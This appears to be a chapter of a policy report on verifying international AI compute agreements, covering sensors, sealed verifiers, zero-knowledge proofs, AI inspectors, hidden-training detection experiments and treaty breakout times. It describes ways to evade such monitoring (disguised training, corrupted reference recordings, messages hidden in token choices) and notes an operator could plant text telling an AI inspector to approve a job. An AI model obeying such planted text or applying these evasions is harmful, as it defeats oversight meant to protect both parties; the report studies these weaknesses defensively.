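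At that rate, it would take millions of years to smuggle out a one-terabyte model. But a search for software flaws can produce a very short useful result. A 1,000-character description of a flaw takes about 8,000 bits, which the operator could send in less than a week. Controlling outgoing data is therefore a weaker safeguard against hidden cyber work than against moving a secretly trained model. Cankaya and colleagues accept that hidden computation with very short results remains a risk, and say that other checks have to measure how busy the chips are.

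The operator could hide far more data in the wording of a model's answers. If the verifier tolerates small differences when it repeats a job, the operator can choose between nearly equivalent words to spell out a message. Cankaya and colleagues estimate that this could carry 0.1 bits per token, or 40 million bits a second for the whole cluster, enough to smuggle out the one-terabyte model in under three days. Exact repetition would close this channel, so they treat achieving it as the most urgent problem. Their design still needs an experimental test, and they expect a small team to need a few months to build a demonstration device.

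Taps can also help test what a machine has in its memory. In a method that Cankaya treats as optional, the verifier fills the memory with random data and then requests randomly chosen pieces of it, which the machine must return within a very short time. If the machine returns the correct data in time, its memory has no room for a hidden model. The test interrupts normal work for tens of minutes, or for hours if it includes storage drives.

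### Analogue sensors

Power meters and temperature sensors are much simpler than taps, and the verifier can install them without access to any data. They show whether the chips did more work than the log contains, but they can't confirm that a declared job took place. The verifier therefore also has to re-execute a sample of the jobs to check that they are genuine.

A few ordinary meters can measure the power used by a whole data centre, but the reading includes cooling, networking and other equipment. The verifier has to estimate how much of it went to the chips. Measuring each chip separately avoids the need for this estimate but may require changes to every server. Meters could run continuously or switch on at random moments, so that the operator can't slow its chips just before a reading. Inspectors would also have to look for hidden cables and backup generators.

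The verifier must trust its model of how power relates to computation, although the weather can change that relation. When Meta trained Llama 3, for example, the speed varied by 1 to 2 percent with the time of day. To keep the readings from being used for espionage, Baker and colleagues suggest following the IAEA's practice, in which inspectors read the logs on site under the owner's supervision and the owner may examine a random selection of the devices.

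### Combining the sources

Baker and colleagues treat these three sources as part of a six-layer system. The other three layers are whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff and national intelligence. Each layer should be able to expose a violation by itself, so that a flaw in one does not make the whole system fail. For example, faking a power reading might require the help of technicians, who could tell an inspector about it.

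For the interviews, the agreement could require the operator to send staff regularly to an office that the verifier protects, so that nobody can tell which of them reported something. The staff could also compare the operator's claims with what they have seen at work. Training an advanced model involves hundreds of people, but running one takes fewer, and automation may reduce the number further.

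Extra layers help only if they cover the same gap. A sensible cheater will look for the easiest way through, so Baker and colleagues judge a system by its weakest part. Three independent ways of confirming declared jobs would be of little use if the verifier had no good way to find undeclared ones.

### Keeping secrets during the check

The re-execution in step 4 requires the operator's most valuable files, including its model weights. Baker and colleagues suggest a trusted cluster in which the two sides divide control. The verifier supplies and guards the machines, so it knows the results are genuine. To protect its files, the operator controls the room around the machines, blocks radio signals, supervises the staff and limits how much information comes out.

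*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* calls mutually trusted computing of this kind "a tall order". Cankaya tries to avoid needing it by using at least three small clusters, one belonging to the operator, one to the verifier and one to a third party. All three run the same analysis on the same records, and nothing leaves the room until their answers agree. They need different hardware and software, because a shared flaw could let an attacker take over all three. The installation might fit into three server racks, which the two sides could guard far more closely than a data centre.

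Repeating AI work quickly takes fast chips, which are also the hardest to trust. Cankaya proposes that a small, simple computer supervise each fast chip. The small computer would give the chip the inputs but withhold the answer that the operator had claimed, so a sabotaged chip couldn't just return that answer.

The sealed machines would normally release only a yes or a no. American researchers built similar devices for nuclear arms control, called CIVET and TRIS, which analysed the radiation from a warhead and showed inspectors only whether it passed. Those devices performed one fixed measurement, while an AI verifier would need machines that can run large models and new analysis software. Even a yes-or-no system can leak a little, because a machine could deliberately give a wrong verdict and block the release of a result, which would send one bit to its owner. The parties would therefore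 have to agree how many faults they will tolerate.

Zero-knowledge proofs could remove the need for sealed machines. Such a proof shows mathematically that a statement is true without revealing why. For example, the operator could prove that its model turned a certain input into a certain output while keeping the model's weights secret. The verifier could check the proof on its own computer.

These proofs still take a great deal of computing time to produce. Cankaya reports that the zkLLM system took 803 seconds on an A100 chip to prove that a model with 13 billion parameters had processed 2,048 tokens. By the rule of two operations per parameter per token, the same chip, running at 40 percent of its peak speed, would process those tokens in about 0.4 seconds, so the proof took nearly 2,000 times as long.

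Sampling makes this burden more manageable. Cankaya considers a fleet of 200,000 chips that answers 17 billion requests a day. If the operator set aside 100 chips for generating proofs, those chips could produce about 11,000 proofs a day. If all the proofs succeeded, the verifier could be 95 percent confident that less than 0.028 percent of the requests broke the rules, which could still be nearly 5 million requests a day. Cankaya estimates that the same assurance would take 1,000 chips for a model 100 times as large, although this extrapolates from much smaller models.

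At the measured rate, an A100 would need more than a year to prove every step of one 100-million-token attempt at the simulated network attack. Another obstacle is that the proofs use whole numbers, while AI models use rounded fractions. Most current proof systems also require the operator to publish the model's general structure. Cankaya therefore treats zero-knowledge proofs as a second option for when they mature.

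### What repeated totals can reveal

If the verifier never sees a record and learns only how much compute the operator used, a single total reveals little beyond the size of the business. Repeated totals also reveal changes in use. A sudden rise at a military data centre might reveal that a new model has arrived or that an operation is about to begin.

Subtracting one reported total from another can reveal more than either total does alone. If the operator reports a total for all its sites and another for all but one, the difference is the use at the omitted site. Rolling totals have the same weakness. If the operator each day reports its use over the last 90 days, the change from one report to the next equals the newest day's use minus the use on the day that dropped out. A rival that knew the use on each of the first 90 days could work out the use on every later day exactly.

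Yes-or-no answers need similar care. A verifier that could repeatedly ask whether a total is above a number of its choice could halve the range of possible totals each time. Twenty answers would narrow it to a millionth of its original size. The agreement should therefore fix the questions in advance. Operators could also report totals in broad bands, over long periods or after a delay, but each of these makes the totals less useful for detecting a breach.

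The hashes can also reveal how busy the network was, though the contents stay secret. If each hash covers a fixed number of packets, more hashes arrive per hour when traffic is heavier. The operator could hide this by sending meaningless traffic at quiet times, but that would use up network capacity and add to the records it has to keep.

### Telling defence from attack

None of the three sources of evidence shows the purpose of a job. Only the sealed machines could look for it, because they handle the actual prompts and answers.

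A human inspector who read the samples would learn the operator's secrets, so Cankaya suggests using an AI model as the inspector. The sealed machines could wipe its memory afterwards. He mentions two similar existing systems. Anthropic's Clio analyses how customers use the company's models and shows its staff only general summaries. It has detected coordinated misuse, but Anthropic chose not to connect it to automatic enforcement. In a research design called Agentic Witnessing, an AI auditor reads private files and can answer only "true", "false", "unsure" or "error". That design relies on security features inside chips, so it has the same trust problems as attestation.

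An AI inspector could estimate capability consumption by sorting sampled jobs by type, which is simpler than judging their purpose. If the inspector examined 10,000 jobs, chosen in proportion to their compute, and classed 200 of them as searches for software flaws, it would estimate that such searches used about 2 percent of the operator's compute, with a sampling error of about 0.3 percentage points either way. The inspector's mistakes could cause a larger error. If it wrongly put 1 percent of all other jobs in this category, it would estimate a true share of 2 percent as about 3 percent.

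Judging whether a search is for defence or attack is much harder. The inspector could look for clues such as the address of a foreign network, an attempt to avoid detection, or a patch at the end of the job. Suppose it examines 3,000 searches, of which 30 are preparations for an attack. If it recognises 80 percent of those and wrongly flags 5 percent of the others, it will flag 24 real cases and about 149 innocent ones. To tell them apart, the operator would have to disclose more about each flagged job, and some of those details would reveal unrepaired flaws in its own country's systems.

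Both sides would also have to trust the inspector. An operator that can study the inspector in advance can learn to phrase an attack as routine maintenance, or plant text in a job that instructs the inspector to approve it. But without studying it, the operator may suspect that the verifier has trained it to look for secrets. Baker and colleagues suggest making some tests public and keeping others confidential. Cankaya's design would also let the verifier examine old records again with better software, so a cheater would have to fool future inspectors as well as the present one. But the operator would then have to keep sensitive records for years, and they could be stolen.

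Even a perfect inspector could fail when a state searches for flaws in a program that its rival also uses, because the state can decide what to do with any flaw it finds after the job has finished.

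## How accurate are the sensors in experiments?

In three experiments published in 2026, researchers tried to tell from a chip's electrical readings what kind of work it was doing. They usually succeeded, but they used at most eight chips at a time and looked mainly for training. Compute accounting also requires knowing how much work the chips did, and the results there are much weaker.

### Telling training from other work

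The current a chip draws depends on the work it is doing. At the end of each training step, the chip updates the model's weights, which moves a lot of data through memory but needs little arithmetic, so the current briefly dips. Inference doesn't update the weights, so it lacks this dip.

For *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) clamped a current probe around the power cables of a single Nvidia H200 chip. They made 930 recordings of five seconds each, at about 10 million readings a second. The recordings covered 17 downloadable language models with 4 to 21 billion parameters, each doing inference and three forms of training. They also covered 25 other activities, including leaving the chip idle.

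They then built a classifier, a program that learns from labelled examples to sort recordings into categories. It first detects whether the chip is doing AI work, then whether that work is training or inference. It was 97 percent accurate on models that were not among its examples. Labelling every recording "training" would have been 55 percent accurate. Accuracy barely fell when they kept only one reading in 256, so simpler equipment would probably work.

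The 97 percent may depend on details of the analysis. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, 2026) describes a similar classifier that reached 91 percent. It was built from the same recordings, but with fewer measured features and a lower sampling rate.

Nvidia's chips also have built-in monitoring. Rahman and Tajdari (2026), in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, recorded nine of its readings once a second, including power, temperature, clock speed and memory use. Their 1,404 runs on nine types of chip, from a laptop processor to the B200, totaled about 117 chip-hours. A classifier using 30 seconds of readings at a time separated training from all other work with 98.2 percent accuracy. It missed 1.1 percent of the training and mistook 3.06 percent of the other work for training.

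Accuracy depended on the variety of chips a classifier had learned from. One that had learned from eight types was more than 99 percent accurate on the ninth, but one that had learned only from a consumer chip was often wrong more than half the time on data-centre chips. Patterns over time also mattered, because in a separate test 101 of 286 jobs that were not training had the same ratio of arithmetic to memory traffic as training, so a classifier using a snapshot of that ratio would have mistaken them for training.

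Built-in readings are inexpensive, but they pass through software that the operator controls. Rahman and Tajdari say their result holds only if the chip protects the readings from tampering and signs them, and if the verifier can confirm that the monitoring program is genuine. An external probe avoids these conditions, but it needs access to the hardware and, according to Gargiulo and Kulp, probably continuous on-site monitoring.

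In both studies, detection fell when operators disguised their training as other work.

### Comparing a chip with its declared work

Kimpson's monitor, described in a paper that appeared on 24 November, is trained only on the declared work and flags anything else, so it needs no examples of forbidden work or of attempts to hide it. He recorded 23.4 hours of current on one H200 running a model with 168 million parameters, about 600 times smaller than the 100-billion-parameter model in the earlier examples. The declared work was reading prompts, generating answers and sitting idle.

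The monitor scores each five-second stretch of current by how much it differs from the declared work. The threshold is the score that 5 percent of stretches in separate recordings of declared work exceed. An alarm starts when three of five consecutive stretches score above the threshold. A new stretch starts every second, so an alarm can come quickly.

On the test day, Kimpson hid training episodes lasting 5 seconds to 4 minutes inside declared inference. The monitor detected all 188 that he scored, with a median delay of 3.0 seconds, and raised one alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work. In 47 of the 188 cases, an alarm was already on when the episode began, so the median delay comes from the other 141. He counted the 47 as detected after checking that the alarm was mostly off between episodes.

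An alarm means that the work doesn't match the declaration, but the chip may not be training a model. Undeclared work unrelated to AI kept the monitor in alarm 99.8 percent of the time. If an agreement requires operators to declare everything, the alarm is correct, but the verifier still has to find out whether the undeclared job matters.

### The reference recording

The monitor depends on recordings of declared work, which Kimpson calls the reference. Making these recordings on the operator's machine avoids having to transfer results from one chip to another, but the operator also controls the software there. If the operator trains a model while the verifier is recording, the monitor can then classify training as normal. In Kimpson's trials, this caused the monitor to miss hidden training, and it raised no alarms on declared work.

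An honest mistake can have the same effect. The reference consists of one set of recordings that teaches the monitor what declared work looks like and another that sets the alarm threshold. When Kimpson left idle time out of both sets, the monitor was in alarm for 99.97 percent of the idle time on the test day, which a verifier would notice at once. When Kimpson left it out of only the first set, idle time differed so much from the recordings in that set that it pushed the threshold above the scores of hidden training. The monitor then missed all 188 episodes of hidden training but raised no false alarms, so it looked better than the working version.

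The verifier can test for this by running some training openly and checking that the monitor flags it. The working monitor flagged all such training, and the one with the inflated threshold flagged 0.17 percent. The test can fail, because in another trial a corrupted monitor still flagged open training but missed a better-hidden run.

Making sure that no training takes place during the recording would be safer, but the verifier would need another way to know what the chip is doing, which is the problem the sensor is supposed to solve. Still, guarding one machine for a few hours is easier than guarding a data centre for years. Kimpson compares the difficulty to checking nuclear warheads against a template, where inspectors must first establish that the template is a real warhead.

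The monitor's reference recording also needs upkeep. In a rough check, the monitor used about four minutes of recording from one day as its reference. It flagged 29 percent of the same kind of work on other days, compared with 11 percent of the rest of the run the recording came from. Kimpson therefore recommends recording over several sessions. The reference has to include every kind of declared work. When he left out prompt reading, the monitor flagged all of it. Commercial data centres serve many models and replace them often, and he did not test how much recording they would need.

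### False alarms on 100,000 chips

One alarm in 8.8 hours sounds like a low rate. If it held for each of the company's 100,000 chips, they would raise

$$\frac{1}{8.8} \times 100{,}000 \approx 11{,}000 \text{ alarms an hour.}$$

If 100 of the chips were secretly being used for training and the monitor flagged every one within the hour, fewer than 1 percent of that hour's alarms would be correct.

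The true rate could be very different, because a single alarm says little about how often alarms occur. If they arrive at random, one in 8.8 hours is compatible with anything from about 300 to 63,000 an hour for 100,000 chips, using a 95 percent confidence interval. The total also combines very different activities. Kimpson gives separate upper limits for them, each with 95 percent confidence:

| Declared work on the test day | Hours | Alarms | Upper limit per chip | Same limit for 100,000 chips |
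|---|---|---|---|---|
| Idle | 8.35 | 1 | 0.6 an hour | 60,000 an hour |
| Generating answers | 0.475 | 0 | 6.3 an hour | 630,000 an hour |

The chip was idle for almost all of this time, whereas operators of commercial data centres try to keep their chips busy. The half-hour of real inference produced no alarms, but it was too short to rule out a high alarm rate. The test day also included no prompt reading.

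Showing that a monitor is good enough would take far more data. Suppose a verifier could investigate ten false alarms a day from 100,000 chips, or one per 240,000 chip-hours. To show with 95 percent confidence that the false-alarm rate is no higher than that, researchers would need about 720,000 chip-hours of declared work without an alarm. A thousand chips could provide that in 30 days.

Rahman and Tajdari's classifier would also produce many false alarms at this scale. If all 100,000 chips were doing permitted work and the classifier mistook 3.06 percent of that work for training, it would wrongly flag roughly 3,000 chips at any moment. Repeating the test wouldn't necessarily help, because a job that looks like training in one half-minute may well look like training in the next.

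### Fewer alarms through pooling and follow-up

A higher threshold would reduce false alarms, but raising it much above the 0.629 used for Kimpson's monitor would cause the monitor to miss some hidden training. Declared work scored between 0.39 and 0.68, while open training, the best-hidden training and undeclared non-AI work scored between 0.66 and 0.71.

Pooling evidence over time looks more promising. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, simulated the power draw of a whole data centre and looked for large training runs in windows of five minutes. At a false-alarm rate of 1 percent per window, an honest site would produce about three false alarms a day. To avoid this, they combined the windows into one running test. For each window they calculated $p$, the chance that a site without a large training run would score at least as high, and turned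 it into a factor:

$$e = \frac{1}{2\sqrt{p}}$$

The test multiplies these factors and raises an alarm when the product exceeds 1,000. A window with $p = 0.01$ gives a factor of 5, so four in a row make 625 and a fifth sets off the alarm. An ordinary window with $p = 0.5$ gives a factor of about 0.7, which lowers the product. For an honest site, the factors average 1 or less. If the site's windows are independent, the product has at most a 0.1 percent chance of reaching 1,000, however long the verifier watches. In 2,000 simulated days without a large training run, the test raised three false alarms.

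The drawback is a slower response. Against the most effective disguise tried, the test caught 44 percent of training runs within an hour and 87 percent within a day. In a small trial, the same disguise nearly doubled the compute needed to train a model to a given standard. At a false-alarm rate of 0.1 percent a day for each chip, 100,000 chips would raise about 100 false alarms a day instead of 270,000. Nobody has yet demonstrated that rate with readings from real chips, whose false alarms may be less independent than simulated ones.

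A verifier could also pool evidence across chips, because a large training run keeps many of them busy together. If it ignored alarms unless at least four of the eight chips in a server raised one in the same minute, the whole site would produce a false alarm about once in two months, assuming Kimpson's single-chip rate and independent errors. Real errors would coincide more often, since chips in the same server usually run the same job and software. The rule would also miss work that uses only a few chips. That matters little for finding a large training run, but it could matter for detecting a search for software flaws, which an operator can run on one server.

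The remaining alarms need a follow-up check, for which the verifier could re-execute some of the chip's declared jobs. If an automatic comparison explained 99 percent of 11,000 alarms an hour, people would still have to look at about 110 an hour. Kimpson likens an alarm to an anomaly in nuclear safeguards, which starts an inquiry but is not itself a finding of cheating. The number of inquiries governments would tolerate is a political question.

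### From the kind of work to the amount

In *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, Kimpson and colleagues calculated how much hidden work a power meter could miss, assuming that the meter is perfect and that the declared work really ran. They measured the energy per operation on an Nvidia A100, which ranged from 0.79 to 19.5 picojoules (trillionths of a joule), a factor of 25, depending on the number format and the data.

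A verifier that has confirmed the type of number in the declared work can narrow this range. For 16-bit numbers, it ran from 1.10 to 2.19 picojoules. The operator can do the declared work at the low end while the verifier has to allow for the high end, and the difference is energy for hidden work. The cheapest hidden operations, on 8-bit integers, cost only 0.51 picojoules. The limit is therefore

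$$\text{hidden operations} \leq \frac{(2.19 - 1.10) \times \text{declared operations} + \text{uncertain overhead}}{0.51}$$

where the overhead is the energy the chip uses apart from its calculations, also in picojoules. If the declared work fills 42 percent of the chip's capacity, the first term allows hidden work equal to 90 percent of capacity, and the overhead adds 26 percent. The total is 116 percent of what the chip could do in the whole period with 16-bit numbers. The chip has time for this, because it is free for 58 percent of the period and handles 8-bit integers twice as fast.

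The 116 percent figure is a worst case that may be impossible to reach in practice. Kimpson and colleagues also made pairs of runs that used the same total energy, one with hidden work and one without. The hidden work came to as much as 41 percent of capacity, so the most that could be hidden from a meter of this kind is between 41 and 116 percent.

More information lowers the limit considerably. Each row here includes the knowledge in the rows above it:

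| What the verifier knows | Largest hidden work it cannot rule out |
|---|---|
| Total energy and the type of number in the declared work | 116% of capacity |
| Energy cost of the declared work, from repeating it at a known clock speed | 34% |
| Hidden work costs at least as much as the language-model calculations they measured | 7.1% |
| The chip stayed warm and loaded throughout | 5.9% |

Unless the verifier knows the clock speed, repeating the declared work leaves the limit at about 100 percent. No method of checking the clock speed is ready for use, though an antenna beside the rack might pick it up. The 34 percent limit also depends on the verifier's chips using nearly the same energy as the operator's. The energy use of four A100s matched to within 2 or 3 percent, but the paper has no measurements for different chip models.

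Kimpson and colleagues do not give a limit for a whole site, where the operator can also choose how to divide work among chips. If the single-chip figure of 5.9 percent carried over to the company's 100,000 chips, the hidden work could reach $4.6 \times 10^{25}$ operations in 90 days. That is about five times the 3 percent remainder in the accounting example, and enough to generate 230 trillion tokens with a model that has 100 billion active parameters.

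### Sites, larger models and hostile states

Large training runs may be easier to recognise than the single-chip tests suggest. The chips alternate between calculating and exchanging results about once a second, which makes the whole site's power draw rise and fall in the same rhythm. On a single busy A100, the rhythm changed the power by only 0.4 percent, because the chip had no others to wait for. In the simulated data centre, Kimpson and colleagues detected at least 96 percent of undisguised training runs within five minutes, at a false-alarm rate of 1 percent. The meter has to take at least two readings a second and average each over no more than half a second.

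That result comes entirely from simulated data, because measurements from real sites are proprietary. The training part of the simulation is based on published figures, but much of the inference part had to be invented. A rhythm can also have innocent causes, such as requests that arrive at regular intervals, large batches of inference, and the chip's own power management, which produced a similar signal on a real A100. Batteries that smooth a site's demand on the electricity grid could hide the rhythm, in which case the verifier would need a meter between the batteries and the chips.

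The models in the chip experiments were also small by current standards. Rahman and Tajdari trained models of up to 70 billion parameters on no more than eight chips in one machine. All the hardware in these studies came from Nvidia, but a treaty would have to cover Google's and Huawei's chips as well.

A state could also adapt to the sensors by buying the same chips and the same probe and practising in private until its hidden work went undetected. Rahman and Tajdari came closest to testing this. They ran five rounds in which they improved the disguises and then the classifier, and in the last round they gave the attacker full knowledge of the classifier. Kimpson's monitor was tested only on fixed disguises that nobody had tuned to evade it.

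All three chip experiments looked for training, and Kimpson also tested undeclared work unrelated to AI. None tested for undeclared inference, where a declared model does an undeclared job, such as searching a foreign government's software for flaws. This is the most important missing test for capability consumption. The chip would read and write tokens as it does for any other customer, so there is little reason to expect its current to be distinctive.

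## What agreements could verified amounts support?

A government can use a much less accurate count to tell whether its rival's AI use has doubled than to tell whether the rival has stayed below a ceiling. Sensors too inaccurate for a strict treaty may therefore be good enough for a modest one.

Harack, Trager and colleagues, in *Verification for International AI Governance*, a 2025 report from the University of Oxford, sort possible AI agreements into five families and judge how well states could check each other's compliance:

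| Family | Example | Verifiable today? | After five years of serious effort? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transfer knowledge | Sharing what one knows about AI risks | Yes, if the sender accepts the risk of misuse | Yes, on the same condition |
| Transfer resources | Sharing AI chips | Yes, if the sender accepts the risk of misuse | Yes, on the same condition |
| Pool resources | A joint project with an international goal | Yes | Yes |
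| Prepare for emergencies | Detecting dangerous computations and responding to them | No | Maybe |
| Regulate | Rules for computing in data centres | No | Yes |
| Regulate | Rules for AI-enabled weapons | Very limited | Limited |

The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, which published the report, says that agreements resembling older treaties on sensitive knowledge or dual-use goods are about as verifiable as those treaties were. The new difficulty is checking rules about computation. The ratings allow for unfavourable conditions, such as fast-improving algorithms and rules that cover secret military uses. But the "yes" rating for data centres depends partly on a neutral facility where both sides could run checks on secret data. Harack and colleagues say this facility is crucial, but that its security problems have no publicly known robust solution.

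### Yearly totals

In the least demanding agreement, each side would tell the other once a year how much computing its organisations had done. A country with 100,000 chips, each achieving $4 \times 10^{14}$ operations a second, would report about $1.3 \times 10^{27}$ operations. An error of 30 percent would be tolerable, because the other side could still rule out a true figure twice as high. The exchange could prevent an arms race based on exaggerated guesses, though it wouldn't limit anybody's use.

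Diplomats call such steps confidence-building measures. *Confidence-Building Measures for Artificial Intelligence* (Shoker, Reddie and colleagues, 2023) gives examples from military history, including hotlines, exchanges of data on troop movements and invitations to watch exercises. These measures are often voluntary, so a government can join without staking its credibility on a treaty. They can start small and grow into formal rules, but governments can also abandon them easily.

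*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis et al., 2025), a draft treaty from MIRI, includes a similar exchange among the early steps towards a full agreement. Every year, the United States and China would confidentially tell each other what their most consequential AI systems do, what hardware runs them, and where their data centres are, but would keep model weights and algorithms secret.

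The Oxford report's "yes" for sharing knowledge is too generous if applied to totals. Harack and colleagues note that a state can fairly easily check the research it receives, but may never be able to tell whether the sender also did secret research. Undetected secret work would also make a total wrong, because a total has to include every data centre. They also note that states have not consistently followed the World Health Organization's disease-reporting rules during major health emergencies.

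### Notice of large runs and sudden rises

States could agree to give advance notice of large training runs, since a yearly total would come too late to serve as a warning. The verifier would need to know whether any single run had exceeded an agreed number of operations. If that number were well below the dangerous level, an estimate within a factor of two would be accurate enough. Notice would keep a rival from mistaking a planned run for a secret project, and an unannounced large run would breach the agreement whatever its purpose.

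The notice has to come before the run, because a large data centre can finish one quickly. The 100,000 chips would complete $10^{26}$ operations in 29 days and $10^{24}$ in about seven hours. Current sensors suit this kind of agreement best, because they were designed mainly to recognise training. Further training of existing models needs its own rule. Scher and colleagues set a lower limit for it to prevent large changes to models trained before the agreement, many of which already exceed the draft's main limit.

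Running finished models rarely involves one huge job, so an agreement on their use would need a different trigger, such as a sudden rise in a country's total. The verifier would need to measure the change from one month to the next. If a meter always reads 10 percent too low, the error cancels out of the percentage change. Random errors would still affect it, so if each monthly figure has a standard error of 5 percent, the comparison has an error of about $\sqrt{2} \times 5 = 7$ percent. By the formula from the plutonium accounts, the verifier could reliably detect a rise of about 23 percent.

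Such a rule could keep a state from rapidly building up for a cyber campaign without anyone noticing. The other side could ask about a sudden rise over a hotline and might learn that a popular new product had caused it. But growth of 3 percent a month would never trigger the alarm, although it compounds to 43 percent in a year. The rule would also miss a data centre that always ran at full capacity and switched from customers' work to searching for flaws. This option is closest to the emergency family, which Harack and colleagues consider unverifiable today.

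### Ceilings and ratios

A ceiling limits total computing over a period. It could prevent a large build-up, but it needs much better measurements because an accusation of cheating could end the agreement. With a standard error of 10 percent, a verifier could reliably detect a breach only if use exceeded the ceiling by about a third. Reducing the error to 1 percent would allow it to detect an excess of about 3 percent.

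The verifier also has to cover nearly all the chips. Harack and colleagues imagine a system that perfectly checks 80 percent of a state's hardware, and say that whether the other 20 percent matters depends on the purpose of the agreement. It might not matter for a yearly exchange of totals, but under a ceiling, a state could use its whole allowance on the chips the verifier can see, then use the rest to exceed the limit by a quarter.

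A ratio would limit each side's use relative to the other's. For example, each might agree to use no more than 1.5 times as much as its rival. Each government knows its own total, so it only has to verify the other's, with the same accuracy as for a ceiling. A ratio leaves room for economic growth, and better algorithms don't weaken it if both sides have them. It would prevent one side from getting far ahead, but both could still become more dangerous. The side that was behind would also have to accept its position.

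MIRI's draft is an example of a strict ceiling, although it applies to training and leaves the use of existing models largely free. Its aim is to prevent superintelligence, meaning AI that is substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks. Scher and colleagues propose these limits:

- Nobody may train a model with more than $10^{24}$ operations. The Chinese model DeepSeek-V3 took about three times as many.
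- Training with between $10^{22}$ and $10^{24}$ operations needs written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site.
- Any group of chips more powerful than 16 H100s must be in a declared facility that inspectors can monitor.

The limits on chips and training complement each other. By the draft's estimate, 16 H100s would need 7.3 days to reach $10^{22}$ operations and two years to reach $10^{24}$. A small unmonitored group could therefore break the lower limit, but breaking the upper one would be impractical.

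Scher and colleagues warn that if someone had already trained a model that could cause a catastrophe when run, an agreement would also have to control inference, using more invasive means. Models that can attack weakly defended networks already exist, so a ceiling on cyber work would need some of the controls that the draft avoids.

The draft also has to account for better algorithms. Scher and colleagues cite a historical trend in which the training compute needed for a given capability falls by two-thirds each year. If the trend continued for three years, $10^{24}$ operations would achieve as much as $2.7 \times 10^{25}$ do now. They would therefore ban research that advances general AI, though they concede that restricting research is normally a bad idea. The head of the treaty's technical body could also lower the limits immediately for 30 days, after which the governing council would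 have to approve the change.

### Computing reserved for defence

Two states could agree to reserve a share of their computing for defensive work, such as repairing software they both use. They would then have to verify the amount of one kind of work, which is closer to capability consumption than any total. It is also the hardest amount to check inside a rival's own data centres.

A minimum amount of defensive work is easier to prove than the absence of attacks. If the agreement reserves 10 percent for defence, the operator has to document only that share and can show finished repairs as evidence. A modest error would matter little if the operator did more than the minimum. The rule could keep states from neglecting defence, but it wouldn't restrict what they do with the other 90 percent.

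A joint facility would avoid much of the difficulty, because the parties would need to count only the chips each had supplied and the hours those chips ran. Harack and colleagues list pooling resources for defensive AI as one option, and rate pooling as verifiable today because members of an international institution can usually see how it uses their contributions. They cite the European Coal and Steel Community, which pooled industries central to its members' security.

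Sharing the results would be harder. Each government would learn about flaws that the other had not yet fixed, and open-source maintainers already receive reports of flaws much faster than they can fix them. The facility could send reports only to the maintainers, but the governments would then have to trust its staff.

Placing chips in a neutral location also makes a state's promise to stay in the agreement more credible, according to Harack and colleagues, because the state would lose those chips if it left. Rivals could move more chips to neutral territory in step with each other as trust grew.

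### When detection deters cheating

Verification can discourage cheating even if it sometimes fails. In the simplest version, a state has a reason to comply if

$$p \times C > G$$

where $p$ is the probability of detection, $C$ is the cost of being caught and $G$ is the gain from cheating. Suppose hidden work would bring a state a gain of 20, and getting caught would cost it 100 in sanctions and lost trade. Any chance of detection above 20 percent would then be enough. If the gain were 200, even certain detection would not deter the state, because it would lose only 100.

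The gain could be that large if the first state to reach some capability won a decisive advantage, for example by disabling its rival's defences. The winner might also be strong enough to ignore sanctions, so a larger gain would also mean a smaller penalty for being caught.

The formula assumes that the cheater keeps its gain even if others catch it. If they can stop the work in time, the cheater gains only when it escapes detection, and the condition becomes

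$$p \times C > (1-p) \times G, \quad \text{or} \quad p > \frac{G}{C+G}$$

The verifier now needs a 67 percent chance of detection in time if the gain is 200, and 95 percent if it is 2,000. Early detection can therefore deter even a state that expects a very large gain, but only if it is close to certain. Available methods for finding small hidden data centres fall far short of that.

A government's temptation to cheat depends on how much it believes it would gain. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) starts from the view that if anyone builds superhuman AI with present methods, the most likely outcome is catastrophe. A leader who believed this would see nothing to gain by cheating. Another might see a chance to dominate, or fear that a rival was already cheating. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that leaders could end up weighing the danger of a rival's secret project against abandoning the agreement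 and building the technology themselves.

### How long a breakout takes

Detection comes in time only if the verifier can act before the breakout time has passed. Suppose the 3 percent of computing that went unexplained in the earlier accounting example was a secret training run on 3,000 of the 100,000 chips. To reach $10^{25}$ operations, ten times the limit in MIRI's draft, the run would take

$$\frac{10^{25}}{3{,}000 \times 4 \times 10^{14}} \approx 8.3 \times 10^{6} \text{ seconds} \approx 96 \text{ days}$$

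The time depends heavily on how many chips the violator uses and how much computing it needs:

| Chips in the violation | $10^{24}$ operations | $10^{25}$ operations | $10^{26}$ operations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3,000 | 10 days | 96 days | 2.6 years |
| 20,000 | 1.4 days | 14 days | 145 days |
| 100,000 | 7 hours | 2.9 days | 29 days |

If the 96-day run began just after a yearly report, it would finish almost nine months before the next one. If reports were due every 90 days, the next would arrive six days before the run ended. Under Scher and colleagues' rules for disputes, the accused state has five days to explain itself and must admit inspectors within 24 hours of the council calling for an inspection. Those steps would take up all six days even if the council decided instantly. If reports were monthly, the first would arrive 66 days before the run ended.

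Frequent reports also give the verifier more chances to expose the run. If each report has an independent 30 percent chance of exposing it, three monthly reports together have a 66 percent chance, compared with 30 percent for one quarterly report. Harack and colleagues expect inspected parties to prefer longer delays, which protect their secrets, and verifiers to prefer shorter ones, but they say both may come to want quick checks because these can make cooperation more stable.

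Better algorithms shorten the warning time by reducing the computing a run needs. If that amount fell by two-thirds each year, the 96-day run would take 32 days after one year and 11 days after two. The draft by Scher and colleagues therefore requires continuous verification at every declared site, as well as updated lists of chips at least every 90 days.

As the bottom row shows, even perfect monitoring leaves little time to respond if a state openly breaks the agreement and uses all its chips. Scher and colleagues accept this risk so that people can keep using existing AI. They estimate that if governments dismantled the chips and the factories that make them, a violator might need a decade or more to rebuild.

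A finished model can be used for attacks with almost no breakout time. At the speed in the example, 3,000 chips could complete 3,000 attempts at AISI's simulated network attack in about 14 hours. No practical reporting interval would give warning of the first attempt, though a short one could limit the number of attempts made before someone noticed.

### Equal totals and unequal danger

Two rivals that use the same amount of computing can pose very unequal threats if attacks need less computing than defence. Suppose that protecting a network takes 10 units of computing and attacking one takes 1 unit. If each rival uses 100 units, a verifier that counts only computing would report that they were equal. But one could spend 90 units on defence and 10 on attack, protecting 9 networks and attacking 10, while the other did the reverse, protecting 1 and attacking 90.

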